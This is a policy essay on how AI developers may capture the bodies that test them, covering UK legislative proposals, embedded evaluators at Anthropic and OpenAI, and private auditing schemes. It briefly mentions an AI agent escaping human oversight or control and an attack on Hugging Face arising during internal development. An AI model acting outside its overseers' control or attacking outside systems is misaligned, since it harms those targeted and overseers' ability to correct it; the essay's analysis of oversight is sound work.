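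Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to gather information after someone loses oversight or control of an AI agent. When MPs debated the bill in late November, Chi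 Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

Miller's reading fits better with the stated purpose of understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow, so the practical scope may not be clear for some time. Neither commentator describes a general duty to give AISI every new model before release.

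The EU AI Office can already demand access, and release figures from the EU give some idea of how such a power affects developers. Smith cites a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulation, but Britain had no compulsory testing, so its 7% must have other causes, and data protection law may explain part of the EU's figure. The gap of four percentage points is therefore a very rough guide to how a British testing law might affect releases.

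A law would also have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledges, firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could forbid a company to sell an untested model to British customers. But the company could decline to sell in Britain, or the US government could forbid it to hand the model over. Either way, AISI would have less access than it does now.

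### More power, more reason to capture

Under Stigler's theory, a body that can delay a valuable release should attract more lobbying and job offers than one that can only write reports. Ball argues against a central government regulator partly on grounds of political economy.

The counterargument is that a body without powers is already exposed to industry influence, because a developer can stop an AISI test just by refusing to take part, which is cheaper than lobbying. Compulsory powers would remove that option. They would also let outsiders look for favouritism by comparing how the regulator had treated different companies, much as Tabakovic and Wollmann did with patent decisions. Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the limits, so winning over AISI's testers would not be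 enough to get a model released.

This reply is persuasive only if the regulator publishes its decisions. Secret powers would give companies more to gain from capture without giving outsiders anything more to examine. Dividing the work also means that two bodies have to hire from the same small pool of experts, and a regulator that couldn't judge AISI's evidence might turn to the companies for help.

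### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for this. Outside testers have usually examined a model shortly before release, but some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Apollo argues that a pre-release test could not have caught the problem behind OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do this kind of work itself, but its argument applies equally to AISI's pre-release tests.

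The two companies have carried out the promise quite differently.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with office space and company hardware | Six people, for four months |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to treat them like colleagues who work on risk | OpenAI approves employees in advance; Apollo must involve the company before any substantive talk with others |
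| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, and Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply that no standards for such work exist yet, that the company expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other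 employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's announcement confirms many of the restrictions.

Before signing, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Evaluators learn much less from frightened staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

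#### Who pays and who chooses

The companies choose their evaluators. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic also pays Accenture for its evaluation work, while non-profits would use their own funds. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, the kind of tie that a group of evaluators warned against in an open letter. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. When the British government assessed Hogarth's shares, it considered Faculty, a consultancy, outside AISI's scope.

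Evaluators can also have incentives other than payment. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire is said to have turned the offer down, but an offer like that would make it harder for any evaluator to stay independent. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and only those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing part of Anthropic's latest risk report. Anthropic will consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards, which gives SecureBio a reason to review the report favourably, though it may be perfectly frank.

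Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but says the comparison is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). The largest difference is that an AI company can choose and dismiss its evaluators, while a bank has no such power over its examiners. Embedding therefore moves the risk of capture from a government institute to a private one. METR's terms at Anthropic still allow it to see and publish a great deal, and they would be a good model for an evaluator appointed by someone other than the company.

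#### Audits required by law

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, and California's 2026 laws support them. A legal requirement prevents developers from skipping audits, but a developer that can choose its auditor may still look for a lenient one. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued securities paid for the ratings.

Two academic proposals would have private bodies oversee AI companies. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the required results, license private regulators and check their performance, and make companies buy the services of one of them. Under Ball's voluntary scheme, several government-authorised private bodies would compete, and developers that accepted oversight by one of them would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

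Competition may produce better testing methods, which is much of its appeal. But it also gives every private regulator a reason to please its customers, so both schemes depend on a government willing to withdraw a licence. Companies would then have a reason to capture the licensing office. Clark's company, Anthropic, would be one of the customers.

A public body would reduce the risk, instead of just moving it, if it assigned the auditor and paid a fixed fee from a common fund, because the developer could not then reward a lenient report with repeat business. The British committee's proposed regulator could do this under its power to require independent verification, but it would have to find auditors with no other significant business with the developers.

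### What to do first

A ranking by how much each measure would reveal for its cost looks quite different from a ranking by how much it would change.

| Rank | Measure | What outsiders would learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish the testing agreements | Whether a developer can block a report, and how it can withdraw | Lawyers' time and harder bargaining |
| 2 | Fix a date for results | Which models the institute tested, and what it found | Some developers may refuse tests |
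| 3 | Publish interests and recusals | Who has a financial stake, and where testers used to work | Some loss of privacy |
| 4 | Have a public body appoint embedded auditors | What happens inside a company before release | Fees, and scarce experts |
| 5 | Require developers to submit models | Who resists testing, if the regulator publishes its decisions | A new law and possibly delayed releases |
| 6 | Guarantee independence and funding | Little directly, though ministers could suppress less | A new law, and about $70 million a year for CAISI to match AISI |
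| 7 | Lengthen cooling-off periods | Almost nothing | Recruits who never apply |

The agreements come first because one document could settle questions about dozens of tests. The case for a legal duty would be much stronger if they turned out to give developers a veto. If they left the decisions to AISI, a publication rule might be enough for now.

The legal duty would probably reduce the companies' power over AISI more than any other measure, but it ranks fifth because it would take at least one parliamentary session and might fail if Washington objected. The first three measures could begin within months in Britain, and ministers could reverse them if developers did stop sharing models. Longer cooling-off periods come last because they would deprive the institutes of the people they find hardest to replace and reveal nothing about the officials who stay.
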